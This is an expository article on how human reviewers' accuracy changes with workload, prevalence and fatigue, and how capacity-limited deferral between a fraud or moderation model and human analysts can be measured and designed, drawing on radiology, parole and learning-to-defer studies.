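People may adjust to costs less than the formula prescribes. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), paying more for some targets than for others helped people find the rare ones. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

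People may also adjust to prevalence less fully than the formula predicts. The results from Evans and colleagues imply that the radiologists' c was about 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, roughly a sixth of the shift that the formula gives for a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1%. If the fraud analyst also moved only a sixth of the way, she would catch 57 frauds in the longer queue and wrongly stop 55 legitimate purchases. By sending her more purchases, the merchant would then catch more frauds but also cause 44 more false alarms.

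### The order of cases

Two reviewers who go through a batch in the same order may both be least accurate on the same cases. In English breast screening, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, so reversing the order for one of them might catch cancers that both would otherwise miss. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, which covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software assigned about 37,700 batches, typically of 35 women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

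Reversing the order made almost no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers viewed cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The confidence interval for the difference runs from two fewer cancers detected per 10,000 women to four more, which excludes the hoped-for gain of five. Callback and disagreement rates were also almost the same.

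Two features of the trial could have hidden a small benefit. Readers did not follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. At most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed this decision.

Readers became stricter about asking for further tests as they went through a batch, so a woman near the front was more likely to have a reader ask for them. However, the order made no difference to the overall number of callbacks.

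The batches in CO-OPS followed the ordinary flow of screening, with cancers rare and spread throughout, so it did not test a queue sorted by risk. If a fraud analyst receives the riskiest purchases first, she sees many frauds early in her shift and few later, so prevalence changes within the shift even if the daily total is fixed.

A burst of targets can affect how people judge the cases that follow. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people less strict about reporting targets, and this lasted into the next stretch of rare targets. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, distinguish two possible causes of such changes. People may respond to having just seen a target, or form an expectation of how common targets are. If seeing a recent target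 affects judgment, order can change accuracy even when the analyst knows the prevalence of the whole queue.

Some researchers use this carry-over as a remedy by inserting cases with a known target and telling people the answer afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), such cases reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the inserted cases showed the same kind of target. A merchant who inserted only stolen-card frauds might do little to help detect other scams.

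The previous decision can have the opposite effect. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to avoid repeating their previous decision. One explanation is that people expect a random sequence to alternate more than it does. An analyst who has just blocked two purchases may hesitate to block a third, even if the evidence is just as strong.

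In a randomly ordered queue, every purchase is equally likely to follow a fraud, so a reviewer's average accuracy already includes the effects of case order. A policy that shuffles its queue probably doesn't need to account for them separately. If the policy sorts by risk instead, accuracy measured on a shuffled queue may no longer apply.

### Fatigue and hard cases

Deferral policies tend to send reviewers the hard cases, so it matters whether fatigue reduces accuracy more on those than on easy ones. The experiments by Krupinski and colleagues do not show whether it does. The fall in accuracy in their first fracture test is an average over easy and hard cases. In their later test, they found no fall for major fractures, perhaps because tired readers can still see obvious injuries easily. But half the readers in the first test were residents, so experience could explain the difference between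 the tests just as well.

Signal detection theory gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose half the cases are positive, the reviewer sets her cut-off midway between the means of the positive and negative distributions, and fatigue reduces her d′ by 10% on every kind of case.

| Cases | d′ when rested | Accuracy when rested | Accuracy when tired | Extra errors per 100 | Relative increase in errors |
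|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1.8 | 6% |
| Medium | 2 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 2.5 | 16% |
| Easy | 4 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 1.3 | 58% |

The medium cases have the most extra errors. The reviewer was already close to guessing on the hardest cases, so her accuracy had less room to fall, and she had a wide margin against error on the easy ones. The relative increase in errors is largest for the easy cases, at 58%, and applying that figure to hard cases would greatly overestimate the harm. However, real fatigue may not reduce d′ evenly, and the pattern would change if the reduction were mainly on hard cases.

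There is some evidence that performance declines more over time when the work is demanding. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the vigilance decrement is largest when events come quickly or when people must compare each item with one in memory. In the study of airport baggage screeners, performance held up fairly well over time at a low or medium pace but declined at a high one.

A policy that removes easy negatives may tire the reviewer faster, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect the higher prevalence to raise her sensitivity. The remaining cases may be harder to tell apart even before she tires. The 140 legitimate purchases in the merchant's top 200 are there because the model scored them as suspicious, and they may look suspicious to the analyst too. If that lowered her d′ on the top 200 from 2 to 1.5, she would catch 34 of the 60 frauds instead of 43.

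## Measuring the accuracy curve in a working system

A merchant can't learn from studies of radiologists and laboratory volunteers how much accuracy his own analysts lose as their queue grows, so he has to measure it. The log of past decisions is the obvious source, but it can be misleading. If he groups the alerts by hour or by daily volume, the share of correct decisions can fall steeply even when no analyst has become less accurate. A real loss of accuracy can also fail to show up in the comparison.

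### Why raw logs mislead

Suppose a senior analyst is right on 90% of alerts and a junior analyst on 80%, at any hour and under any load. The senior handles 80% of the alerts by day but only 20% in the evening, and the junior handles the rest. Logged accuracy is then 88% by day and 82% in the evening, although neither analyst tires. This is confounding, because the mix of analysts changes with the hour and also affects accuracy.

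The mix of cases can change too. CT scans made up 77% of the emergency reports that Wu and colleagues studied, but about 89% of those written between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. Busy days may differ from quiet ones in similar ways. During a sale, a merchant gets more purchases and more first-time customers, whose history the analyst can't look up.

If the deferral policy sends the analyst the 100 purchases the model is least certain about each day, those 100 will tend to be harder on a day with 6,000 purchases than on a day with 2,000. Her accuracy would then fall on busy days even though her workload stayed the same. The log also contains no human decisions on the purchases that the model kept, so it can't be used to measure how accurate she would be if the policy began sending them to her.

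Outcomes arrive late and only for some cases. A customer may take weeks to report a fraud, so recent shifts look better than they were. The merchant also learns the truth only about purchases that the analyst approved. If an analyst with a d′ of 2 reviews the earlier example's queue of 200 purchases, 60 of them fraudulent, and uses a cut-off of 1, 7.5% of the purchases she approves are fraudulent. If she lowers the cut-off to 0.5 late in the day, the figure drops to 4.0%. This looks like an improvement, but she also refuses 21 more legitimate purchases, and the log does not record these as mistakes.

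### The parole rulings

A well-known study of judges shows how hard it is to infer fatigue from records. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. The paper suggests that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they take the easier option of leaving things as they are. But the study did not measure fatigue, and because nobody knows which rulings were right, it concerns leniency rather than accuracy.

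The argument holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues reported that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges knew nothing about the next case when they chose to take a break. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers noticing.

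Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Excluding postponed decisions, prisoners with a lawyer succeeded 67% of the time and those without one 39%. If a session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall by 28 percentage points even if the judge never tired. That drop is large but much smaller than the reported one. The two are not quite comparable, because Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as rejections. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for lawyers, but did not report whether it was as steep.

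Even a random order can produce a decline if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who makes no errors, grants 36% of requests and works in sessions of about an hour. Favourable rulings took longer in the original data, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among cases that fit is therefore

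(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The simulated judge raises the rate at the start of each session by carrying longer cases over from the previous one. In the simulation, the rate fell from about 45% to almost zero. Danziger and colleagues had also left the last 5% of each session out of their graph. Leaving it out made the simulated drop larger, and produced a drop of about 15 points even when the judge could not predict how long the next case would take. Glöckner does not claim to explain the whole effect. His judge starts at 45% rather than 65%, and he estimates that time management contributes 15 to 45 points.

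*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed 804 new rulings from the same parole boards, including those at the end of each session. The success rate fell from 60% to around 30%. With controls for the judge, the prisoner and the presence of a lawyer, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The decline persisted among prisoners with and without lawyers, and was smaller but still present without the first three or the last three cases of each session. Cases early in a session were no longer than later ones, which counts against Glöckner's explanation.

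Some decline therefore seems likely, but it is much smaller than the one that made the study famous. Doubts remain because Meier and colleagues excluded 779 of their original 2,360 cases as postponed, and postponements became more common later in a session. The explanation of how the cases were ordered has also changed. In 2011 the order was said to depend on when the lawyers arrived, but in 2025 officials said that the prison service had set it at random. A merchant can avoid this kind of dispute by having software shuffle the queue and record the order.

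### Test cases, shuffled queues and second reads

In the strongest design, the merchant inserts test cases, which are purchases whose true status it already knows, at random positions in the ordinary queue. The analyst decides them without knowing which they are. Random placement makes early and late test cases equally hard on average, and the merchant can score the decisions immediately.

The test cases should resemble the purchases that the policy defers, with similar model scores and no old dates that would reveal them as tests. Past purchases are an imperfect source, because the merchant mostly knows about frauds that an analyst or the model once approved. Analysts will probably do worse on these than on ordinary frauds. The comparison between quiet and busy periods is still fair if both use cases from the same pool, but the measured accuracy may be too low in both.

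Inserted test cases also change the queue they are meant to measure. Adding ten to a shift of 100 increases the load by 10%, unless the policy defers ten fewer real cases. If the queue normally contains three frauds and half of the test cases are fraudulent, prevalence rises from 3% to 7%, which may make the analyst more willing to call a case fraudulent. Keeping prevalence at 3% would take more than 30 legitimate test cases for each fraudulent one. Analysts who know that their employer is testing them may also take more care, which could hide a decline in accuracy that would occur without the tests. The merchant should not share the results with analysts until the study ends, because feedback can shift their cut-offs.

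If test cases are scarce, shuffling the whole queue makes the ordinary cases comparable across positions. Shuffling in small batches keeps urgent cases from waiting long. Shuffling also allows a simple check for chance patterns. Meier and colleagues applied this check to the parole data by randomly reassigning the positions 500 times, estimating the effect of position each time, and comparing the real estimate with those 500. But shuffling doesn't solve the problem Glöckner raised, because an analyst who leaves a complicated alert until after lunch will still make the last cases before lunch look easy. The software should therefore record each case's assigned position and make her finish any open case before she takes a break. Skipped cases must stay in the analysis, or a tired analyst could improve her score by skipping the difficult ones.

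A shuffled queue still needs a source of correct answers, and a second read can supply one. The second reviewer should be rested and should not see the first decision, its time or the load. Suppose the first reviewer is right with probability a and the second with probability r, they err independently, and there are only two possible answers. They then agree with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

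With r at 95%, a fall in a from 90% to 85% lowers agreement from 86% to 81.5%, so the second reviewer's errors make the decline look slightly smaller. Fatigue in the second reviewer is a more serious problem. If r falls from 95% to 90% at night while a stays at 90%, agreement drops from 86% to 82%, and the first reviewer seems to have become less accurate. If a tired second reviewer can see the first decision and lets errors stand, the first reviewer instead looks more accurate than they are, as may have happened at the Shanghai hospital.

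### Varying load at random

To measure the effect of load, the merchant has to vary it himself, because under all of these designs busy days still differ from quiet ones in other ways. Each morning the software could randomly assign each analyst a cap of 10 or 20 alerts an hour and leave the surplus to the model. It should choose the deferred alerts at random from those that qualify, because keeping only the hardest under the low cap would change the difficulty along with the load. The merchant should also compare days by the assigned cap rather than by the number of alerts the analyst completed, since analysts complete fewer when the alerts are hard.

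In the parole data, the number of cases decided and the minutes spent on them had a correlation of 0.72. When Danziger and colleagues included both in one analysis, only the number of cases had a significant effect, but they describe this as no more than a hint.

Drawing separate caps for the morning and the afternoon would separate cumulative workload from time on shift more cleanly. If two analysts both handle 10 alerts an hour after lunch, but one handled 80 that morning and the other 40, a difference in their accuracy on test cases at the same hour would reflect cumulative workload. If both handled 40 in the morning and now face 10 and 20 an hour, they differ in current load. This second comparison works best early in the afternoon, before their totals diverge much, and any backlog from the morning should go to the model at lunch.

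### Comparing reviewers with themselves

Differences between reviewers can hide the effect of a shift. In the study by Wu and colleagues, seniors corrected 13% of one junior radiologist's day reports and 61% of another's. If the merchant assigned some analysts to heavy loads and others to light ones, he would mostly be measuring differences between the analysts. Each analyst should work under every condition, so that her general skill cancels out when he compares her results across conditions.

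The 14 junior radiologists' correction rates were on average 2.3 points lower at night than by day, with a margin of error of about five points. Individual differences ranged from 14 points lower at night to 13 points higher, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Chance variation in samples of this size would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The shift may therefore have affected people differently, although the wider spread could also be due to different seniors checking different reports.

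Separate curves for sensitivity and specificity are especially important when the test cases contain more frauds than the real queue. Suppose a heavy load makes an analyst stricter about calling a purchase fraudulent, so that her sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and her specificity rises from 85% to 90%. On test cases that are half fraudulent, her accuracy falls from 87.5% to 85%. In a real queue with 10% frauds, it rises from 85.5% to 89%. A single accuracy curve from the test cases would point in the wrong direction for the queue. With two curves, the merchant can work out accuracy at prevalence π as

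π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

He can also weight missed frauds and false alarms differently. The formula doesn't adjust for changes in strictness caused by prevalence, so the prevalence in the test queue should stay close to that in the real one.

### How many test cases

Suppose the merchant wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no fall. The number of test cases he needs in each condition is

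n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 680. At ten test cases a shift, that is 68 shifts under a light load and another 68 under a heavy one.

| Fall in accuracy | Test cases per condition | Shifts per condition |
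|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% | 97 | 10 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 20 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 68 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,839 | 384 |

The fall in the first fraud example, from 90% to 75%, would show up within weeks. Detecting an effect like the one in the brain and spine scans, where errors rose from 1.59 to 2.58 per 1,000, would take about 33,000 cases in each condition. Only large logs have enough cases to detect changes that small, and confounding is hardest to exclude in logs.

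The figure of 680 applies to sensitivity and specificity separately, so to detect a five-point fall in either, the merchant needs 680 frauds and 680 legitimate purchases in each condition. At four minutes a case, the 2,720 test cases across the two conditions would take analysts about 180 hours.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same analyst resemble each other. If different analysts worked in each condition, the required number of decisions would grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of test cases per analyst and ρ measures how alike one analyst's results are. Even a ρ of 0.02 corresponds to analysts whose true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of nearly five points. The merchant would then need at least 14 analysts in each condition to reach 80% power, however many test cases each one decided.

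Comparing analysts with themselves removes most of this penalty, but load may still affect some analysts more than others. Suppose eight analysts work under both loads, and their individual drops in accuracy have a standard deviation of three points. The study then needs about 1,060 test cases per condition instead of 680, and somewhat more once the analysis allows for having only eight analysts. Decisions from the same shift also resemble each other, since a bad night affects all of them. Meier and colleagues handled this by treating each judge's rulings on a given day as a cluster, which gave them 88 clusters from 804 rulings.

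### Fitting a curve to sparse data

Few merchants will have thousands of test cases for each analyst. A model with few parameters makes better use of the data than a separate estimate for every load and hour. A simple choice is

log-odds of a correct decision = analyst's baseline + b × load + c × cases so far + d × hours on shift

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of being right. Modeling the log-odds keeps the predictions of p between 0% and 100%. The merchant fits the model once to the fraudulent test cases to get the sensitivity curve, and once to the legitimate ones to get the specificity curve.

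At loads that were not tested, the predicted accuracy depends on the form chosen for the curve. Suppose accuracy is 90% at 10 alerts an hour and 85% at 20. The model above predicts 87.7% at 15 an hour. A curve that stays flat up to 15 and then drops fits the two measured points equally well but predicts 90%. Telling these two predictions apart would take about 2,900 test cases per condition. With fewer, the merchant can tell which tested cap did better, but not where between the caps accuracy starts to fall. He knows even less about loads above 20.

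Pooling data across the team improves the estimates for individual analysts. An analyst who decided 40 test cases under each load might show a fall in accuracy of 15 points when the team's average fall is four. Her figure has a standard error of about 7.4 points, so much of the gap is probably chance. If the true falls vary between analysts with a standard deviation of three points, her own result should have a weight of 3²/(3² + 7.4²), or about 14%, and the team average should have the rest. The best estimate of her fall is 5.6 points. The estimate for an analyst with hundreds of test cases would be much closer to her own result.

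The deferral policy has to account for uncertainty in the estimated accuracy curve. With 683 test cases, a measured accuracy of 85% under a heavy load has a confidence interval from about 82% to 88%. If the model is right on 84% of the same purchases, the merchant doesn't know whether the model or a person should decide them on a busy day. He can sample many plausible curves from the statistical model fitted to the test results, calculate each candidate policy's expected errors under every curve, and compare the averages. A policy that does well only on the best-fitting curve may depend on a detail that the test cases were too few to establish.

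## Deferring under a fixed review capacity

A merchant who can't measure exactly how his analysts' accuracy changes with workload can still limit how many alerts they receive. The standard deferral rule compares human and model on one case at a time, so it doesn't account for how many cases it has already deferred. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues called for deferral systems that manage capacity limits. Several methods optimize the assignment of cases within each reviewer's given capacity, while treating the reviewer's accuracy on each case as fixed.

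### Caps and prices

If a fraud analyst can review at most 40 purchases a day, that limit is a hard cap. Her advantage on a purchase is her chance of being right minus the model's. Each deferred purchase uses one of her 40 reviews and adds her advantage on it to the expected number of correct decisions. The best policy is therefore to rank the day's purchases by advantage and defer the top 40, or fewer if she beats the model on fewer than 40.

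The penalty c(x) in the standard rule can have the same effect. If it has the same value c for all purchases, the policy defers a purchase only when the analyst's advantage over the model is at least c. But the merchant can't always control the number of deferrals by adjusting c. In the first fraud example, the analyst was right on 90% of 100 similar purchases and the model on 80%. The policy defers all 100 if c is below ten percentage points and none if c is above ten, so no value of c produces a queue of 40.

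Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, had a similar problem on a standard collection of small photographs. They wanted the model to decide 20% of the cases and added a training penalty for missing that target. The trained policy deferred every case when the penalty had a low weight and none when it had a high weight. Searching between the two weights did not help.

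The right threshold also depends on how many purchases arrive. Suppose that, among the purchases on which the analyst beats the model, her advantage is spread evenly between 0 and 20 points. On a normal day there are 100 such purchases, and a threshold of 12 points selects the 40 on which her advantage is largest. The table shows what happens if the merchant keeps that threshold on other days.

| Purchases on which she beats the model | Best threshold | Extra correct decisions at the best threshold | Extra correct decisions at 12 points |
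|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 points | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 12 points | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 17.3 points | 7.5 | 6.4 |

On the quiet day, half of the reviewer's 40 slots stay empty. On the busy day, 120 purchases qualify for review, so her slots are full a third of the way through the day, and the model decides the afternoon's purchases, including those that would benefit most from her review.

To find the best threshold, the merchant would have to know all of the day's purchases in advance. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same objection to a common way of testing deferral methods, in which researchers rank an entire test set and adjust the threshold until they reach the target coverage. A working system has to either collect cases into batches before assigning them or adjust the threshold as the queue changes.

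### Sharing alerts among several analysts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) takes the batch approach. Its method, DeCCaF, assigns bank-fraud alerts to analysts using a capacity matrix, which sets the number of alerts each analyst may take in each batch. If the batches are days and an analyst is off on Tuesday, her entry for Tuesday is zero. The bank can change the matrix every morning without retraining. Some earlier methods instead set a fixed penalty for using each analyst's time during training, so they can't adjust to a rota in this way.

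In DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent, and a second model estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then uses both sets of estimates to assign the whole batch of applications at once.

The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas most earlier methods for teams need a decision from every analyst. It takes the case and the analyst's identity as inputs, so it can learn from the whole team's decisions which cases are hard and then adjust for the individual. But the records must contain a fair sample of each analyst's work. In the tests by Alves and colleagues, past alerts went to analysts at random. If a bank has always given its hardest alerts to senior staff, it has few records of juniors deciding such alerts, so the model has little data for predicting how accurate juniors would be on them.

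Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all alerts, including those that will probably go to analysts. Some other methods let the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep, which could make it perform poorly on the extra cases it must handle when several analysts are away.

For each case i and each option a, the solver has an estimated chance p(i, a) of a correct decision. The options are to accept the application automatically, to reject it automatically, or to send it to one of the analysts. A(i, a) is 1 if case i goes to option a and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the assignment that maximises

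Σᵢ Σₐ p(i, a) A(i, a)

subject to two conditions: each case goes to exactly one option, and each analyst receives the number of cases in the capacity matrix. (The paper prints this as a minimisation, which must be a slip, since its text describes maximising the chance of correct decisions.)

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each review two alerts and have four to split between them. The model does worse than either analyst on all four.

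| Alert | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right | Ana's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| 2 | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 4 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

Ana is better on every alert, so the standard rule sends her all four, and the expected number of correct decisions is 3.64. If each analyst can take only two alerts, a simple approach is to go down the list and give each alert to the better analyst until she has two. Ana takes alerts 1 and 2, Ben takes 3 and 4, and the expected number falls to 0.96 + 0.93 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 3.34.

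The best assignment gives Ana the two alerts on which her lead over Ben is largest. She takes 3 and 4, Ben takes 1 and 2, and the total is 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.94 + 0.88 = 3.57. Her two reviews add the most accuracy where Ben would do badly, even though she is least accurate on those alerts.

The best assignment can change when some errors are more serious than others. If an error on alert 2 is five times as serious as an error on any other alert, Ana's five-point lead there counts as 25 points. She should then take alerts 2 and 3 and leave alert 4 to Ben.

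The best assignment also depends on whether the capacity matrix gives an exact number of alerts or a maximum. If the model were right on 95% of alerts like the first, the model should keep that alert and one of Ben's places should stay empty, which raises the total to 3.58. This is possible only if the matrix gives a maximum. DeCCaF's standard form requires each analyst to receive exactly the stated number, though Alves and colleagues note that a bank can turn this into an upper limit.

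They use CP-SAT, a free constraint solver from Google, and saw no significant gain from running it for more than 60 seconds. With only the two conditions above, ordinary methods for assignment problems find the exact optimum quickly. A constraint solver becomes useful if the bank adds rules, such as keeping two applications from the same household together.

DeCCaF weights each training example by the cost of getting it wrong, so frauds count for more in its estimated probabilities of being correct. Choosing the option with the highest weighted probability minimizes expected cost for a single case. When cases compete for limited review places, the amount at stake in each case also matters, but the published objective does not include it.

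If a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.057, the average stake in an alert with a 50% chance of fraud is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.057 = 0.53. With a 5% chance of fraud, it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.057 = 0.10. A ten-point lead in p(i, a) is worth about five times as much on the first alert as on the second, but the solver gives both the same weight. A bank could correct this by multiplying each p(i, a) by the stake in the case.

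### Tests with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications. These were modelled on real applications, and 1.1% of them are fraudulent. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system had to decide only those. The six scenarios combined two alert settings, which flagged 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, with three costs for a missed fraud, which were about 3.5, 17.5 or 88 times the cost of wrongly refusing a customer.

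Each scenario had its own team of nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. Each analyst handled about a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier. The classifier could have decided far more, but Alves and colleagues limited it to test how well DeCCaF distributes work among people.

The abstract reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without saying what the comparison is. The paper's results by scenario imply these averages:

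| DeCCaF compared with | Average reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| A rival method that also predicts analysts' errors | 8.8% |
| Random assignment to analysts and classifier | 13% |
| Classifier decides every alert | 25% |
| Automatic rejection of every alert | 42% |

The 8.4% is closest to the result of the first comparison, against a method by Verma and colleagues that trains a separate model for each analyst. In that comparison, the reduction ranged from about 6% to 15%. In the scenario with the fewest alerts and the highest relative cost of missing a fraud, DeCCaF did not clearly beat random assignment and had a lower cost in only 14 of 25 test runs.

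Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the team jointly is an advantage, but their comparison also changes how alerts are assigned. The rival method gives each alert to the analyst with the highest score and moves to the next analyst when that one is full, as in the 3.34 assignment above. Their own method solves the whole batch together, which could account for part of the gain. Giving both sets of estimates to the same solver would separate the two effects.

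*FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset for tests of this kind, provides 50 simulated fraud analysts with individual capacity limits and 300 test scenarios. Simulation lets researchers know every analyst's answer to every case, which no bank could collect. But DeCCaF's simulated analysts have the same chance of error on an application whether it is their first or their three-hundredth. Tests with them can therefore show how well a method uses the available review capacity, but not whether people would still perform as predicted when working at full capacity.

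Sending the hardest alerts to the best analysts also distorts their records. Under the best assignment in the example, Ana is right on 87.5% of her alerts and Ben on 91% of his, although she is more accurate than he is on each of the four alerts. A manager who judged them by those figures would reward the wrong person. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make the comparison fair and supply data for retraining.

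### Balancing work across reviewers

DeCCaF follows whatever limits the bank enters, but other methods are designed to distribute work evenly. Nguyen and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that each person and the model may receive. They do this for fairness, since a radiologist on a fixed salary gains nothing from being sent more films, and because an overloaded expert may make mistakes. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50, though a single case can't show that volume caused the error.

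Their method also handles records in which only some experts answered each case. It alternates between estimating the missing answers and the best decision-maker for each case, and retraining its models on those estimates. Between these two steps, it changes the assignment probabilities as little as possible to bring every average share within its bounds. In practice, this lowers an overused expert's probability by the same factor on every case, and the method calculates that factor automatically.

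They tried this on medical tissue images with three experts, who were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of images, and a classifier that was right on 82%. With the classifier deciding about a quarter of the images and no limits on the experts' workloads, the best expert received 46% of all images and the system was 97.42% accurate. An even split among the experts reduced the best expert's share to 26% and the system's accuracy to 96.35%.

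The best expert's accuracy is fixed in this comparison. If the heavier load lowered it by more than 2.3 points, the uneven split would lose its advantage, because that expert handles 46% of the images and a 2.3-point fall on that share would cancel the 1.07-point gap between the two results. With only the first two experts and the classifier deciding about half the images, the gap was 0.44 points, and a 1.4-point fall in the better expert's accuracy would close it. In conference slides on the same method, Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme case, where a policy without workload control sends every image to the 99% expert. To keep the policy's advantage, that expert would have to handle almost four times as many images as under the even split and lose no more than about three points of accuracy.

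An even split can also help when workload doesn't affect accuracy. On a second set of images, with eight experts of similar skill, the balanced version did better. Some experts had performed better in the training data than in the test data, and without bounds the policy relied too heavily on those who had looked best in training.

Bounds on shares do not cap the number of cases. A reviewer assigned 26% of images gets 260 when 1,000 arrive and 780 when 3,000 arrive. The trained policy assigns each case without taking the rest of the day's work into account, and its bounds were set during training, so it can't adjust when a reviewer is ill. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, addresses part of this problem with a method for cases that arrive one at a time while the available experts change. The method learns from each case, using only the outcome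 of the choice it made. The paper's guarantee implies that the method's average shortfall per case against the best policy shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) address a different problem: estimates of accuracy become unreliable when the incoming cases change. A new kind of scam may look unlike anything in the training data, so neither the classifier's confidence nor the predicted accuracy of each analyst is very reliable. Their two methods estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and use the result to switch between deferral policies, within capacity limits. Both outperformed existing methods in fraud-detection tests. An uncertainty estimate based only on the case would not detect an overloaded reviewer, because the length of her queue doesn't affect how familiar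 a kind of purchase is.

### When cases have to wait

A bank can collect a day's applications and assign them together, but a harmful post on a social platform does damage while it waits for review. Lykouris and Weng's model divides time into short periods. The AI makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post as it arrives, and an admission rule determines whether the post also joins the review queue. A wrong provisional decision causes a loss in every period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post.

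The admission rule starts with r, the expected loss per period if no one reviews the post. Suppose 30% of posts of a certain kind are harmful, and that leaving up a harmful post or removing a harmless one causes a loss of 1 per period. The expected loss is then 0.3 if the AI keeps such a post and 0.7 if it removes it. The AI therefore keeps the post, and r is 0.3.

Multiplying r by the post's lifetime ℓ, the number of periods for which people will view it, gives the average loss from leaving the post to the AI. For a lifetime of 10,000 periods, that loss is 3,000. A prompt and correct review would avoid nearly all of it.

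The rule then compares this saving with the congestion that one more post would cause. It admits the post when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same kind already waiting. The weight β converts losses into places in the queue. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of kinds of post and ℓmax is the longest lifetime. With four kinds and a longest lifetime of 10,000, β is 1/200.

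| Kind of post | r | Lifetime | Expected loss without review | Admit if no more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% harmful, long-lived | 0.3 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 15 are waiting |
| 30% harmful, short-lived | 0.3 | 2,000 | 600 | 3 are waiting |
| 5% harmful, long-lived | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 2 are waiting |

Queue length is a good measure of delay because each waiting post adds one period of waiting in every period that passes, so adding up the queue lengths over a day gives the total time that posts spent waiting. The rule also uses queue length to decide how much must be at stake before a post goes to a reviewer. This threshold rises when posts arrive faster or reviewers go home, and falls as the queue shortens, so that reviewers then see posts the rule would otherwise have left to the AI. Nobody has to forecast the day's workload.

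Reviewers next take the oldest post of whichever kind has the highest product of queue length and review speed. This stops any one queue from growing unchecked and favours posts that reviewers can clear quickly.

Platforms typically use fixed thresholds instead, sending a post to review if its estimated harm falls in a middle range. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail badly, using an example in which all posts look alike. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer finishes a review in only half of the periods. Because the posts look alike, a fixed threshold sends either all of them to review or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer with nothing to do, while sending all makes the queue grow by one post every two periods, until reviews come too late to make a difference.

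With r = 0.3 and a lifetime of 10,000 periods as before, but only one kind of post, β is 1/100 and the rule admits posts until about 30 are waiting. An admitted post then waits about 60 of its 10,000 periods. The reviewer is busy almost all the time and decides half of the posts, and the AI decides the other half alone.

Arrivals in this example are steady, so the threshold fails only because it does not adjust to the queue. When arrivals fluctuate, a threshold that suits a normal day also leaves review places unused on a quiet day and fills them too early on a busy one, as the earlier table shows. Staffing changes cause the same problem, since a threshold that suits ten moderators sends far too much work to four.

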